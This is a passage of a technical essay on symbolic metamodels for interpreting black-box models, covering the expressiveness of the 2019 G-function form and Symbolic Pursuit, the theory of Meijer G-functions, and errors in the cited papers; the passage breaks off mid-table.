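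Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, showed how much depends on that assumption. They considered all functions on the unit cube whose values and derivatives up to order $n$ never exceed 1 in size. To approximate every one of them within a small error $\varepsilon$, a spline network of any depth needs at least

$$c\left(\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/(4n)}$$

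coefficients, where $c$ and $\varepsilon_0$ don't depend on $d$. For $n=1$ and $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_0/16$, this is $c\cdot2^d$, so every additional feature doubles the bound. They also point out that ordinary networks can do well on functions made of pieces with few inputs, which Mhaskar and Poggio (the same Poggio) showed in 2016. In their experiments, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks had a strong advantage when each nonlinear piece depended on one feature. The advantage often shrank sharply when a piece mixed several features, and with few parameters the ordinary networks often won.

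This is a serious limitation for general-purpose prediction, but I think it matters less for metamodels.

 Any short formula built from smooth operations already has a smooth decomposition into one-variable functions and additions, because squares can replace the multiplications:

$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

If a black box has no such decomposition, it has no exact short formula of this kind either. Depth does matter, because the two forms that metamodellers have mostly used with G-functions are both shallow.

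### One function per feature and one per product

Alaa and van der Schaar start from Kolmogorov's general formula, but their practical implementation simplifies it drastically. They keep a single outer function and make it the identity, which returns its input unchanged. That leaves a sum of separate functions of each feature, which can't contain any interaction, so they add a function of each pairwise product:

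$$g(x)=\sum_{i}g_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}(x_ix_j)$$

This form has $d+d(d-1)/2=d(d+1)/2$ terms, which is 15 for the five-feature breast-cancer model and 55 for a model with ten features. *Learning outside the Black-Box* criticises expressions of this length as hard to interpret.

Despite its length, the form can't express $x_1x_2x_3$. Each of its terms depends on at most two features, so differentiating it once in each of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives zero. The same derivative of $x_1x_2x_3$ is 1. With independent, uniformly distributed features, the closest the form can get is

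$$\tfrac12(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)-\tfrac14(x_1+x_2+x_3)+\tfrac18$$

Its $R^2$ is high, at $36/37$ or about 0.973, but it gives 0.125 when all three features are zero, where the black box gives 0. A reader would also wrongly conclude from it that the features interact only in pairs.

More surprisingly, the form can't express the paper's own cardiovascular formula, $x_1x_2(1-x_2e^{-x_1})$, although that has only two features. For two features, the form is $g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)+g_{12}(t)$ with $t=x_1x_2$. Differentiating in $x_1$ and then in $x_2$ removes the first two terms and leaves

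$$\frac{\partial^2g}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}=g_{12}'(t)+t\,g_{12}''(t)$$

This depends only on the product $t$, so it must be the same at any two points with the same product. The mixed derivative of the cardiovascular formula is

$$1-2x_2(1-x_1)e^{-x_1}$$

At $(0.8,\,0.5)$ this is 0.91, and at $(0.5,\,0.8)$ it is 0.51. Both points have $t=0.4$, so no choice of $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_{12}$ can work.

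Kolmogorov's general form can express it with two outer functions, at least where both features are positive:

$$x_1x_2(1-x_2e^{-x_1})=e^{\ln x_1+\ln x_2}-e^{(\ln x_1-x_1)+2\ln x_2}$$

This takes four inner and two outer functions, and the paper's diagram of the example also has six functions. So the diagram illustrates the general form. The practical version could only approximate the formula, but its $R^2$ would be at least 0.92, because it includes the multiple of $x_1x_2$ that reached that score earlier.

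### Symbolic Pursuit

*Learning outside the Black-Box* introduced a different form in a method named Symbolic Pursuit. It adapts projection pursuit, a statistical technique that approximates $f$ by a sum of ridge functions:

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k(v_k^\top x)$$

Each $v_k$ is a list of weights, one per feature, and $g_k$ is a function of the weighted sum. The algorithm finds the terms one at a time. It first looks for the weights and function that together come closest to the black box. It then subtracts that term, fits the next one to what remains, and continues until the error is small enough. After adding a term, it readjusts the earlier ones (back-fitting). Traditional projection pursuit uses splines for the $g_k$, and Symbolic Pursuit uses G-functions.

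Symbolic Pursuit produces much shorter formulas than the 2019 form. The paper tested it on neural networks and support vector machines, using five data sets with five random splits each. Of the 50 resulting formulas, 36 had at most two terms and 48 had at most three. On the wine-quality data, which have 11 features, Symbolic Pursuit used one or two terms, while the 2019 form would have had 66. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because each Symbolic Pursuit term can involve all 11 features with different weights.

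Symbolic Pursuit can represent $x_1x_2$, because the identity with two squares above is a sum of two ridge functions, with weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, which uses a more flexible approximation of Kolmogorov's formula, objects that Symbolic Pursuit can't represent even this product, but the objection is wrong as stated.

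There is a complication, however. G-functions may be undefined outside the interval from 0 to 1, so Symbolic Pursuit divides each weighted sum by $\|v_k\|\sqrt d$, the largest value it could have, and replaces negative results with zero. Writing $[z]^+$ for $\max(0,z)$, the argument of each function becomes

$$\left[\frac{v_k^\top x}{\|v_k\|\sqrt d}\right]^+$$

The sum $x_1+x_2$ is never negative, so the first square survives. The difference $x_1-x_2$ is negative in half of the unit square, and there the second term would vanish. A third term with the opposite weights repairs this:

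$$x_1x_2=\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right)^2-\left(\left[\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}\right]^+\right)^2-\left(\left[\frac{x_2-x_1}{2}\right]^+\right)^2$$

At $(0.2,\,0.8)$, for example, the three terms give $0.25-0-0.09=0.16$, the correct product. Symbolic Pursuit can use squares, so it can represent the product exactly.

Two terms aren't enough to represent $x_1x_2$. A ridge function is constant along straight lines, whereas $x_1x_2$ is constant along hyperbolas, so a single ridge function can't equal $x_1x_2$ in any part of the square. Both terms therefore have to be active everywhere, which rules out negative weights. Let the weights be $(a_1,b_1)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$. Each term is constant in the direction perpendicular to its weights, so differentiating along $(-b_1,a_1)$ and then along $(-b_2,a_2)$ reduces both terms to zero. The same two derivatives turn $x_1x_2$ into $-(a_1b_2+a_2b_1)$, which must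 then be zero too. Without negative weights, this happens only if both terms use the same single feature, but then their sum depends only on that feature and can't equal $x_1x_2$.

The objection still matters somewhat in practice. With independent, uniformly distributed features, a single function of $x_1+x_2$ can approximate $x_1x_2$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96. An algorithm that adds terms until the error is small enough may well stop there, and the user would see a function of a sum where the black box computes a product. Some of the one-term formulas for real data could have the same problem, and their short length is not evidence that the black box is equally simple.

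### What each form can express

Symbolic Pursuit can also represent $x_1x_2x_3$, through the identity

$$24x_1x_2x_3=(x_1+x_2+x_3)^3-(x_1+x_2-x_3)^3-(x_1-x_2+x_3)^3-(-x_1+x_2+x_3)^3$$

The last three sums can be negative, so each needs a second term, which makes seven in total. Every polynomial is a finite sum of ridge functions, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the cube. In principle, Symbolic Pursuit can therefore approximate any continuous black box as closely as desired if it uses enough terms. The 2019 form has a fixed number of terms and no such guarantee.

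Schmidt-Hieber notes that sums of ridge functions can't represent every continuous function exactly, and the cardiovascular formula is one of the exceptions. Suppose it were a sum of $K$ ridge functions with different directions. Differentiating once perpendicular to each direction would then reduce it to zero. At most one of these $K$ derivatives is purely in $x_2$, and the others all act at least partly on $x_1$. But the formula contains $x_1x_2^2e^{-x_1}$. One derivative in $x_2$ can't remove the factor $x_2^2$, and no number of derivatives in $x_1$ removes the exponential, so the result can't be zero.

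The table compares the two forms on five functions. The negative entries hold for any smooth one-variable functions, not only for G-functions.

| Black box | 2019 form | Symbolic Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | Exact, one term | Exact, three terms |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | Approximate only | Exact, seven terms |
| $e^{x_1+x_2}$ | Approximate only | Exact, one term |
| $\sin(x_1x_2)$ | Exact, one term | Approximate only |
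| $x_1x_2(1-x_2e^{-x_1})$ | Approximate only | Approximate only |

A method's algorithm may fail to find a function that the method can express. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* tested both methods on functions of two features. On $e^{-3x_1+x_2}$, Symbolic Pursuit had an $R^2$ of 0.96 and the 2019 method only 0.27. The 2019 form can't match this function exactly, but if the features are independent and uniformly distributed, a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$ can already reach 0.93. On $\sin(x_1x_2)$, the 2019 method scored $-2.04$, far worse than a constant would, although it can express the function exactly with a single sine in the slot for the product. Symbolic Pursuit reached 0.98 without being able to express the function exactly. The 2019 form allows a far better score in both cases, so the low scores must come from the functions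 that the algorithm fitted.

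## Meijer G-functions: one formula that contains many functions

Both the 2019 method and Symbolic Pursuit take those functions from a family that the Dutch mathematician Cornelis Meijer introduced in 1936. Beals and Szmigielski, in *Meijer G–Functions* (2013), remark that few mathematicians know the family well, although Mathematica's integration program relies on it. Certain integrals of a product of two G-functions are also G-functions, so a program that can write both factors as G-functions can compute the integral from their parameters.

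Metamodels use the family for a different reason: changing a G-function's parameters can change its type, for example from $\ln(1+x)$ to $x/(1+x)$.

### The gamma function and its poles

The formula is built from the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. It satisfies $\Gamma(k+1)=k!$ for whole numbers $k\ge0$, and more generally

$$\Gamma(z+1)=z\,\Gamma(z)$$

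Writing this as $\Gamma(z)=\Gamma(z+1)/z$ shows what happens near zero. The numerator is close to $\Gamma(1)=1$, so $\Gamma(z)$ behaves like $1/z$ and blows up. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the same kind of blow-up at $-1$, $-2$ and so on. Near $-k$, the function behaves like

$$\frac{(-1)^k}{k!}\cdot\frac{1}{z+k}$$

Such a point is a pole, and the coefficient $(-1)^k/k!$ is its residue. The gamma function is never zero, so $1/\Gamma$ has no poles, only zeros at $0,-1,-2,\dots$

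Residues let us compute integrals as sums. If a function of a complex variable's only singularities inside a closed loop are poles, its counterclockwise integral around the loop equals $2\pi i$ times the sum of the residues at those poles. Integrating clockwise reverses the sign.

### The definition

A G-function has $p$ parameters $a_1,\dots,a_p$ and $q$ parameters $b_1,\dots,b_q$. Two more whole numbers, $n\le p$ and $m\le q$, determine where each parameter goes:

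$$G^{m,n}_{p,q}\left(a;\,b\mid x\right)=\frac{1}{2\pi i}\int_L\frac{\prod_{j\le m}\Gamma(b_j-s)}{\prod_{j>m}\Gamma(1-b_j+s)}\cdot\frac{\prod_{j\le n}\Gamma(1-a_j+s)}{\prod_{j>n}\Gamma(a_j-s)}\;x^s\,ds$$

An empty product counts as 1. For each $s$, the integrand is a power of $x$ multiplied by a weight, so the integral is a kind of continuous sum of powers. The gamma functions in the numerators give the weight its poles, and those in the denominators give it zeros, which can cancel poles. (A footnote in Alaa and van der Schaar's paper has poles and zeros the wrong way round.)

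| Parameters | Factor | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|
| First $m$ of the $b_j$ | $\Gamma(b_j-s)$ above | Poles at $b_j,\,b_j+1,\,b_j+2,\dots$ |
| Other $b_j$ | $\Gamma(1-b_j+s)$ below | Zeros at $b_j-1,\,b_j-2,\dots$ |
| First $n$ of the $a_j$ | $\Gamma(1-a_j+s)$ above | Poles at $a_j-1,\,a_j-2,\dots$ |
| Other $a_j$ | $\Gamma(a_j-s)$ below | Zeros at $a_j,\,a_j+1,\dots$ |

The path $L$ must separate the poles that extend to the right from those that extend to the left. If $q>p$, it can start and end at $+\infty$, circling the right-extending poles clockwise. If $p>q$, it starts and ends at $-\infty$, circling the left-extending poles counterclockwise. If $p=q$, the first path works for $|x|<1$ and the second for $|x|>1$.

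Alaa and van der Schaar print the last factor as $\Gamma(a_j+s)$ instead of $\Gamma(a_j-s)$, and *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* repeats the error. MathWorld's *Meijer G-Function* gives both the definition above and an equivalent one that reverses the sign of every $s$, where $\Gamma(a_j+s)$ is correct. The 2019 formula seems to mix the two. Algebra programs have the function built in, so the error need not have affected any results.

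The Fox H-function also multiplies $s$ by an adjustable constant inside each gamma function. *A Generalization of the Fox H-function* (2025) describes it as the next step in generality after the Meijer G-function.

### Recovering familiar functions

The simplest useful case has $m=q=1$, $n=p=0$ and $b_1=0$. Only one gamma function remains:

$$G^{1,0}_{0,1}(-;\,0\mid x)=\frac{1}{2\pi i}\int_L\Gamma(-s)\,x^s\,ds$$

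The poles are at $s=0,1,2,\dots$, and the path passes around them clockwise. At $s=k$ the residue of $\Gamma(-s)$ is $-(-1)^k/k!$, with the extra minus because $s$ enters with a minus sign. The clockwise direction cancels that minus, so the integral is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^k}{k!}x^k=e^{-x}$$

If $b_1=b$ instead of 0, every pole moves by $b$ and the result is $x^be^{-x}$. In general, adding $t$ to all the parameters of a G-function multiplies it by $x^t$.

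Surprisingly, the function $x$ itself takes more parameters than $e^{-x}$. Both papers list it as $G^{0,1}_{3,1}(2,2,2;\,1\mid x)$. The weight is

$$\frac{\Gamma(s-1)}{\Gamma(s)\,\Gamma(2-s)^2}=\frac{1}{(s-1)\,\Gamma(2-s)^2}$$

because $\Gamma(s)=(s-1)\Gamma(s-1)$. The only pole left is at $s=1$. Since $\Gamma(1)=1$, its residue, including the factor $x^s$, is $x$. The path is counterclockwise because $p>q$, so the integral is $x$ and the entry is right.

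The misprinted sign affects only this entry in the 2019 table. With $\Gamma(2+s)$ in place of $\Gamma(2-s)$, the residue would be $x/4$, and the integral along the path would not converge.

The last two 2s make $p$ larger than $q$, so the same path works for every $x$. One extra 2 would have been enough. Without either, the weight would be $1/(s-1)$ with $p=q=1$, and the function would be $x$ above 1 but zero below 1, where the rescaled features lie.

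For $\ln(1+x)$, the entry is $G^{1,2}_{2,2}(1,1;\,1,0\mid x)$, with the weight

$$\frac{\Gamma(1-s)\,\Gamma(s)^2}{\Gamma(1+s)}$$

For $x<1$, the path passes clockwise around the poles at $s=1,2,3,\dots$ The pole at $k$ contributes

$$\frac{(-1)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}\cdot\frac{((k-1)!)^2}{k!}\,x^k=\frac{(-1)^{k-1}}{k}\,x^k$$

and these terms add up to the usual series for $\ln(1+x)$.

| $m,n,p,q$ | $a$ | $b$ | Argument | Value of the G-function |
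|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | none | 0 | $x$ | $e^{-x}$ |
| 0, 1, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | $x$ | $x$ |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | $x$ | $\ln(1+x)$ |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | $x$ | $x/(1+x)$ |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | ½, 1 | ½, 0 | $x^2$ | $2\arctan x$ |
| 1, 0, 0, 2 | none | 0, ½ | $x^2/4$ | $\cos(x)/\sqrt\pi$ |
| 1, 0, 0, 2 | none | 0, 0 | $x^2/4$ | $J_0(x)$, a Bessel function |

Summing residues confirms every row. The arctangent entry in the 2019 table has $x$ instead of $x^2$ as its argument, which would give $2\arctan\sqrt x$. The cosine also requires simplifying $k!\,\Gamma(k+\tfrac12)\,4^k$ to $\sqrt\pi\,(2k)!$. SOCR, a statistics website at the University of Michigan, gives this derivation but prints $k!$ instead of $(2k)!$ in its last lines.

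Neighbouring rows show why the family suits gradient descent. Moving the second $b$ from ½ to 0 turns a cosine (up to a constant) into a Bessel function, and moving the last $b$ from 0 to 1 turns $\ln(1+x)$ into $x/(1+x)$. Halfway between the latter two, at ½, the function is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{x}{\pi(1+x)}}\;\operatorname{arsinh}\sqrt x$$

which is still a closed form, though not one that a clinician would welcome. At most values in between, there is no familiar expression at all.

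### Scale factors

The indices $(1,0,0,1)$ give only the functions $x^be^{-x}$, so they include neither $2e^{-x}$ nor $e^{-2x}$. A practical method needs a constant in front of the G-function and another inside it. *Learning outside the Black-Box* puts a weight $w_k$ in front of each term, and its theoretical result about the family uses the argument $s z^r$, with adjustable scale $s$ and power $r$. (This $s$ is a constant, not the variable of integration.)

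The general formula in the 2019 paper has neither constant. Taken literally, it can't produce $e^{-2x}$ as a building block for any choice of indices, because the differential equation below fixes the scale of $x$. The cosine also needs the argument $x^2/4$ instead of $x$.

Beals and Szmigielski state that the family of Meijer G-functions is closed under differentiation and under replacing $x$ with $-x$. If so, the family contains $-e^x$ as well as $e^x$, since replacing $x$ with $-x$ turns $e^x$ into $e^{-x}$, differentiating gives $-e^{-x}$, and a second replacement gives $-e^x$. Their statement that the only nonzero multiple of $e^x$ in the family is $e^x$ itself therefore can't be quite right.

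### Derivatives in x and in the parameters

Differentiating a G-function in $x$ is easy because $x\frac{d}{dx}x^s=s\,x^s$. The operation multiplies the weight by $s$, which equals $\Gamma(1+s)/\Gamma(s)$. Both are gamma functions of the permitted kind, so the result is another G-function with one more $a$ and one more $b$:

$$x\,\frac{d}{dx}G^{m,n}_{p,q}(a;\,b\mid x)=G^{m,n+1}_{p+1,q+1}(0,a;\,b,1\mid x)$$

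Dividing by $x$ lowers every parameter by 1, so the derivative is also in the family. A metamodel's slope in each feature therefore has an exact expression of the same type.

Fitting the metamodel instead requires derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$, which are harder. The derivative of the gamma function is $\Gamma'(z)=\Gamma(z)\,\psi(z)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function. Differentiating with respect to $b_k$, for $k\le m$, therefore multiplies the weight by $\psi(b_k-s)$, which is not a ratio of gamma functions. For example, the derivative of $x^be^{-x}$ with respect to $b$ is $x^be^{-x}\ln x$. At $b=0$ this is $e^{-x}\ln x$, which is not a G-function of $x$ for any choice of indices. Wolfram Research's online catalogue *MeijerG* gives differentiation formulas only with respect to the argument.

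Alaa and van der Schaar use approximate formulas that stay within the family. For the $b$'s, the approximation is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b_k}G^{m,n}_{p,q}(a;\,b\mid x)\approx x^{1-b_k}\,G^{m,n}_{p,q+1}(a;\,b_1-1,\dots,b_m-1,\,0,\,b_{m+1}-1,\dots,b_q-1\mid x)$$

The exact derivative in $x$ also lowers the $b$'s by 1 and adds a 0, so the approximation may be adapted from that formula. The example $x^be^{-x}$ is a simple test. At $b=0$ the approximation equals $-\sqrt x\,J_1(2\sqrt x)$, where $J_1$ is another Bessel function.

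| $x$ | Exact derivative, $e^{-x}\ln x$ | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $-2.08$ | $-0.10$ |
| 0.5 | $-0.42$ | $-0.38$ |
| 0.9 | $-0.04$ | $-0.55$ |

The approximation has the right sign and is fairly close in the middle, but it is about 22 times too small at 0.1 and 13 times too large at 0.9. Gradient descent can still work with poor step sizes, and with one parameter the right sign may be enough. With several parameters, errors of this size could easily send it in the wrong direction. *Learning outside the Black-Box* avoids the problem by computing the gradients numerically, which requires more evaluations of the integral.

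### The differential equation

The rule $\Gamma(z+1)=z\Gamma(z)$ has a further consequence. If $s$ increases by 1, each gamma function in the weight changes only by a simple factor such as $b_j-s-1$ or $1-a_j+s$. Because $D=x\frac{d}{dx}$ multiplies $x^s$ by $s$, these factors translate into derivatives, and every G-function $u(x)$ solves the equation

$$\prod_{j=1}^{q}(D-b_j)\,u=(-1)^{p-m-n}\,x\prod_{j=1}^{p}(D+1-a_j)\,u$$

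For $e^{-x}$ this is $Du=-xu$, or $u'=-u$. In a power series solution of a linear differential equation, each coefficient usually depends on many earlier ones. Beals and Szmigielski explain that equations of this type are essentially the only ones for which each coefficient depends on just the previous one.

The equation also limits where $u$ can have poles or other singularities. Solutions of a linear differential equation can be singular only where the coefficient of the highest derivative is zero. If $p\ne q$, that coefficient is a power of $x$, so $u$ can be singular only at $x=0$. If $p=q$, the coefficient has an additional factor that is zero at either $x=1$ or $x=-1$, depending on the indices. For example, $\ln(1+x)$ has a singularity at $x=-1$.

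### Does the family contain "almost all" functions?

Many functions are special cases of the G-function, but some very familiar ones are not. Alaa and van der Schaar write that it "reduces to almost all known elementary, algebraic, analytic, closed-form and special functions". Beals and Szmigielski point to a standard handbook with 75 formulas for special cases, many of them for products of Bessel functions.

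A G-function of $x$ has at most one singularity apart from $x=0$, so it can't equal the tangent, the hyperbolic tangent or the logistic sigmoid $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, which each have infinitely many poles. The tangent's poles are at $\pm\pi/2$, $\pm3\pi/2$ and so on. The other two functions have no poles at real $x$, but they have infinitely many at imaginary $x$. The sigmoid's are at $\pm i\pi$, $\pm3i\pi$ and so on, where $e^{-x}=-1$.

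A G-function cannot match the sigmoid exactly even on the interval from 0 to 1, where none of these poles lie. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree wherever both can be extended, so the G-function would need to have all of the sigmoid's poles. Adjusting the scale and power cannot produce them. The argument $sx^r$ may produce several singularities, but they all lie at the same distance from zero, whereas the sigmoid's poles lie at infinitely many distances. A sum of finitely many G-functions cannot match the sigmoid either, because its singularities lie at only finitely many distances.

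The sigmoid is common, and even logistic regression, one of the simplest models in medicine, uses it to predict the probability $\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d)$. The 2019 form cannot reproduce that probability exactly, and neither can Symbolic Pursuit, however many terms it adds. The model's log-odds are only a weighted sum of the features, which is another reason to consider matching log-odds.

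A G-function can still fit $\sigma(x)$ very well between 0 and 1, where $\sigma(x)$ stays within 0.004 of a straight line. But the interpretation can be misleading, because a user could get a nearly perfect fit and never learn that the black box contains a sigmoid. A straight line would fit a steep sigmoid such as $\sigma(20x-10)$ poorly.

Composition recovers the missing functions. The first row of the table gives $e^{-x}$, and summing residues shows that $G^{1,1}_{1,1}(0;\,0\mid z)=1/(1+z)$. Putting one inside the other gives

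$$\sigma(x)=G^{1,1}_{1,1}\left(0;\,0\;\middle|\;G^{1,0}_{0,1}(-;\,0\mid x)\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent follows from the sigmoid, since $\tanh x=2\sigma(2x)-1$. For $0\le x<\pi/2$, $\tan x=h(\sin x)$, where $h(z)=z/\sqrt{1-z^2}$. Both $h$ and the sine are G-functions up to constants and scaling.

Kolmogorov's general form allows this kind of composition, so Alaa and van der Schaar's claim is more reasonable for that form. But neither their simplified form nor Symbolic Pursuit can put one G-function inside another.

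### Five index settings

Gradient descent can tune the $a$'s and $b$'s, but it can't tune $m$, $n$, $p$ and $q$, which are whole numbers. *Learning outside the Black-Box* reduces the choice to five settings with the help of an inclusion lemma. The idea is that a larger G-function can imitate a smaller one by cancelling factors. For example, the indices $(2,0,1,2)$ with $b=(0,c)$ and $a=c$ give the weight

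$$\frac{\Gamma(-s)\,\Gamma(c-s)}{\Gamma(c-s)}=\Gamma(-s)$$

which is the weight for $e^{-x}$. The number $c$ can be almost anything. The same cancellation works for the factors with $+s$, so the lemma has two parts. Writing $\mathcal G^{m,n}_{p,q}$ for all the functions available with given indices,

$$\mathcal G^{m-1,n}_{p-1,q-1}\subset\mathcal G^{m,n}_{p,q}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal G^{m,n-1}_{p-1,q-1}\subset\mathcal G^{m,n}_{p,q}$$

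A search with large indices therefore covers several smaller settings. In their supplement, Crabbe and colleagues use the lemma and a handbook to assign familiar functions to the five settings. The functions may have $wx^l$ as their argument and be multiplied by a power of $x$. The weight $w_k$ has to supply constant factors such as the cosine's $\sqrt\pi$.

| $m,n,p,q$ | Familiar functions | $q-p$ |
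|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 2 | sin, cos, sinh, cosh, Bessel functions $J_\nu$ and $I_\nu$ | 2 |
| 0, 1, 3, 1 | Powers of $x$ | $-2$ |
| 2, 1, 2, 3 | Exponentials | 1 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | $\ln(1+x)$, $1/(1+x)$, arcsin, arctan | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1, 3 | Everything in the first row, and the Bessel function $Y_\nu$ | 2 |

By the lemma, the last setting includes every function in the first, so the four settings left after dropping the first would cover the same functions. Keeping the first still makes sense because it has only two parameters to tune instead of four.

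The proposition in *Learning outside the Black-Box* also lists Euler's gamma function among the functions covered, and this is a mistake. As a function of $x$, $\Gamma(x)$ has poles at $0,-1,-2,\dots$, which rules it out in the same way as the tangent. The supplement assigns it to the indices $(2,0,1,2)$, which belong to a different function with a similar name, the incomplete gamma function:

$$\Gamma(c,x)=\int_x^\infty t^{c-1}e^{-t}\,dt=G^{2,0}_{1,2}(1;\,c,0\mid x)$$

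The most likely explanation is that someone misread an entry in the handbook. Nothing else in the method depends on it.

The paper also describes the family as including polynomials. With the five settings, one G-function can give a single power, but not every polynomial. The largest setting has six parameters, plus the scale, the power and the weight in front, for a total of nine adjustable numbers. A general polynomial of degree ten has eleven coefficients, so most such polynomials need more than one G-function.

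The five settings also leave out step functions. Beals and Szmigielski derive one as a G-function with $p=q=1$, which equals 1 for $|x|<1$ and 0 for $|x|>1$. A scale factor could move the jump anywhere, and this would be ideal for a black box made of decision trees. The five settings produce only functions that are smooth for positive arguments, which is consistent with the paper's warning about tree-based models.

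The last column of the table shows a more serious limitation of the 2019 method. The lemma changes $p$ and $q$ together, so it can't connect settings with different values of $q-p$. *Learning outside the Black-Box* observes that the lemma therefore can't put $e^{-x}$ and $\ln(1+x)$ in the same setting. The differential equation shows that they can't share a setting at all. The singularity of $\ln(1+x)$ at $-1$ requires $p=q$, and solutions with $p=q$ grow at most about as fast as a power of $x$ far from zero. But $e^{-x}$ grows exponentially when $x$ is large and negative.

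The 2019 method uses the same setting for every term of the metamodel. So if a black box computes $e^{-x_1}+\ln(1+x_2)$, the method can't recover both parts, even though a sum of separate functions is the right structure. With ten features, trying every combination of the five settings across the terms would require $5^{55}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, separate fits. Symbolic Pursuit avoids this by adding one term at a time and trying each setting for that term.

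Crabbe and colleagues used only the first three settings in their experiments to save time. They list only the inverse trigonometric functions and some Bessel functions as lost, but $\ln(1+x)$ and $1/(1+x)$ are lost too, because all three settings have $p\ne q$ and their functions can be singular only at zero. So no term in the 50 short formulas for real data could have been a logarithm of this kind or a simple saturating curve like $x/(1+x)$, even if the black box had computed exactly that function.

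## Fitting G-functions and turning them into readable formulas

To build a metamodel from G-functions, an optimiser first tunes the parameters until the outputs match the black box's, and then someone has to identify the function those parameters represent. The first step is slow and unreliable, but the second is harder because gradient descent usually ends on a G-function with no familiar name.

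### The 2019 algorithm

Alaa and van der Schaar fix the indices $m,n,p,q$ and the class $\mathcal G$ of allowed expressions in advance. Their algorithm draws $N$ points $X_1,\dots,X_N$ uniformly from the unit cube, queries the black box at each of them, and starts from some initial list $\theta$ of all the $a$'s and $b$'s. At each step it moves $\theta$ a little in the direction that lowers the average squared error:

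$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(G(X_i;\theta_k)-f(X_i)\right)^2$$

Here $G(x;\theta)$ is the metamodel and $\gamma$ is the step size. The gradient comes from the approximate derivatives discussed earlier.

Crabbe and colleagues give an example with a single parameter. The black box computes $e^{-x}$, the metamodel is $x^be^{-x}$, and the loss is

$$L(b)=\int_0^1e^{-2x}\left(1-x^b\right)^2dx$$

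The correct value is $b=0$. The $R^2$ is $-2.6$ at $b=0.5$, 0.89 at $b=0.05$, and above 0.999 within about 0.004 of zero. Descent from a positive $b$ therefore moves towards zero and stops close to it.

Approaching from below is riskier. For $b\le-\frac12$ the loss is infinite, because $x^b$ grows too fast near $x=0$. The algorithm wouldn't detect this, because its average over sample points would still be finite and would depend mostly on the point closest to zero. The same problem can arise with any G-function, because lowering all its parameters by $t$ divides it by $x^t$.

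After the descent converges, the algorithm checks whether every fitted one-variable function belongs to $\mathcal G$. If any does not, the algorithm randomly perturbs the parameters within a ball of radius $\delta$ around the optimum, looking for a metamodel whose functions all belong to $\mathcal G$. The Python library SymPy can help with the check, since its hyperexpand function rewrites Meijer G-functions in terms of named functions, as described in the documentation page *Computing Integrals using Meijer G-Functions*.

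If that fails too, the algorithm replaces the function with a Chebyshev polynomial approximation, a weighted sum of the polynomials $T_k$ defined by $T_k(\cos t)=\cos kt$. This spreads the error fairly evenly over the whole interval, whereas a Taylor polynomial, which the paper mentions as an alternative, is most accurate around one point. All four classes of expressions contain the polynomials, so the algorithm always returns a permitted expression.

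### The test on four known functions

Alaa and van der Schaar tested the algorithm on four functions of one feature, once with $\mathcal G$ set to the polynomials and once with $\mathcal G$ set to the closed-form expressions. For comparison, they ran gplearn, a Python library for genetic programming. Their reported $R^2$ values are in brackets.

| True function | Polynomial version | Closed-form version | gplearn |
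|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-3x}$ | $-x^3+\frac52(x^2-x)+1$ (0.995) | $x^{0.000004}e^{-2.99x}$ (0.999) | $x^2-1.9x+0.9$ (0.970) |
| $\frac{x}{(x+1)^2}$ | $\frac{x^3}{3}-\frac{4x^2}{5}+\frac{2x}{3}$ (0.985) | $x(x+1)^{-2}$ (0.999) | $\frac{0.7x}{x^2+0.9x+0.75}$ (0.981) |
| $\sin x$ | $-\frac14x^2+x$ (0.999) | $1.4x^{1.12}$ (0.999) | $-0.17x^2+x+0.016$ (0.998) |
| $J_0(10\sqrt x)$ | $-7(x^2-x)-1.4$ ($-4.75$) | $I_{0.0003}(10i\sqrt x)$ (0.999) | $-x(x-0.773)$ (0.116) |

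The closed-form version found the right form for three of the four. In the first row, $x^{0.000004}$ is practically 1. In the last, $I_0$ is a modified Bessel function with $I_0(iz)=J_0(z)$, so the formula is nearly exact. However, the paper classifies Bessel functions as analytic, not closed-form. The coefficient $-2.99$ implies that the program included a scale factor, which the paper's general formula lacks.

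The formula for the sine can't be right as printed. At $x=1$ it gives 1.4, but the sine is 0.84, and its $R^2$ over the interval is about $-0.11$. Changing the coefficient 1.4 raises $R^2$ to at most 0.97, because $x^{1.12}$ curves upwards and the sine curves downwards. A power below 1, such as $0.86x^{0.88}$, would reach 0.998, so a misprint seems likely. With or without a misprint, the algorithm didn't find the exact formula, even though the sine is itself a G-function. The cubic in the second row also has an $R^2$ of only about 0.53 as printed, which may be partly due to rounded coefficients.

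The polynomial version failed badly on the Bessel function. A constant would score 0, the best quadratic 0.18, and the best polynomial of degree five 0.99. So polynomials can approximate this function, but this version used too low a degree, and its coefficients were poor even for that degree.

The comparison with gplearn isn't conclusive either. All four of gplearn's formulas use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so its search may not have included exponentials or sines. Those operations are enough to express the rational function, and there gplearn came close but didn't find the exact form.

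The three successes also have something in common that makes them easier than the general problem. Each lies in a small index setting where every parameter value gives a named function:

| $m,n,p,q$ | Value of the G-function for all parameters |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | $x^be^{-x}$ |
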